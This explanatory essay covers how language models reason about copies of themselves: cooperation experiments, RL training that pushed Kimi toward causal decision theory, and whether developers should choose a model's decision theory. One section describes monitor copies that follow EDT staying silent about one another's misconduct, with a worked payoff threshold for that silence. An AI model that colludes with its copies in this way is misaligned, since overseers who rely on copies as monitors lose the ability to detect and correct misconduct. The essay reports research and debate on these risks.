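Telling a model that it faces itself has had mixed effects. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a game in which each received 10 points a round and could put some into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so each point a player put in returned only 0.8 to that player. Some models were told, falsely, that the other player was the same model. When both had instructions to be selfish, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 then put in about 3 points more per round than against "another AI agent". When both had instructions to favour the common good, GPT-4o put in 2.3 points less and Sonnet 4 about 0.4 less. (One sentence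 in the paper has the selfish pairs giving less, but the paper's table shows the opposite.)

Most of these differences shrank to less than a point, and some changed direction, when Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules each round and no longer asked for reasons. Players can also reward or punish each other over 20 rounds, so generosity in this game may have nothing to do with acausal influence. In 2026, Za, Panos and Cuheln came closer to the philosophical question by telling models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Kundu and colleagues cite that study as finding that cooperation depended on whether the players would reach the same conclusion, rather than on whether they were the same model. This is what one would expect from Hofstadter's argument.

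### Training that rewards defection

Further training could change how models now reason about copies of themselves. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever scored well. Many methods compare each attempt with other attempts by the same model. Researchers used such a method to train Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, on prisoner's dilemmas against an identical copy. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

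The training program graded each attempt by the average payoff it would get against the other 15 in its group. If eight attempts cooperate and eight defect, a cooperator averages −0.07 against seven cooperators and eight defectors, while a defector averages 1.07 against eight cooperators and seven defectors. Training therefore strengthens defection until every copy defects and gets 0, although each would have got 1 if all had cooperated. The procedure compares attempts as if the others' choices were fixed, as CDT does.

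The effect extended beyond the games to Kimi's stated views on decision theory. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way. Kimi agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterwards.

The researchers designed the experiment to make the effect as easy as possible to see, and developers are unlikely to train their products on bare prisoner's dilemmas with twins. In ordinary training with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker, and a little training in the other direction might cancel it. Released models have so far trended towards EDT. Still, the experiment shows that a developer could unintentionally change a model's decision theory.

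### Whether to choose an AI's decision theory

Anthropic gives a practical reason to care which theory a model follows. Developers often use one copy of a model to monitor another, and copies that follow EDT might cover for each other without communicating. For example, a model might lose 1 unit of utility by keeping quiet about a copy's misconduct and gain 5 if its own misconduct went unreported. Under EDT, it keeps quiet if its silence raises the probability that other copies keep quiet about it by more than 20 percentage points. Under CDT, it reports the copy. But following EDT could also make it easier for other agents to cooperate with the model, so it isn't obvious which theory a developer should want it to follow.

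Some people therefore want to start shaping these attitudes now. The researchers who trained Kimi think the decision theories of more powerful models may greatly affect the future, and they want to measure the effect in realistic training and test ways to counter it. Even if a developer does nothing, its model will pick up some attitude to copies from its training text or from how it was scored in training.

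The case for holding back is that nobody knows which decision theory to instil. Agents that follow CDT do badly against exact copies of themselves, and those that follow EDT pay the blackmailer. FDT and UDT rely on logical counterfactuals that their supporters can't define in general. Commitment races also give some reason to worry about locking in any theory early. Safety staff at leading AI companies discuss the subject, mostly in connection with copies colluding, but at least one participant in these debates has asked how they can be comfortable when decision theory is so far from solved.

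A developer could instead try to make models better at this sort of philosophy and leave the choice of theory open, as a commenter on Nguyen and Aldred's work had suggested. Cooper and colleagues built their index to measure such progress. It combines DTBench's capability questions with tests of how consistent a model's beliefs are and how well it judges arguments, and leaves out the attitude questions. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of a practical maximum of about 91. Models that can state what each theory recommends are still noticeably worse than experts at telling good arguments about those theories from bad ones.

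If better reasoning does lead models towards EDT or FDT, a developer that improves it will also change how copies of the model treat one another, perhaps before anyone knows whether the change is for the better.
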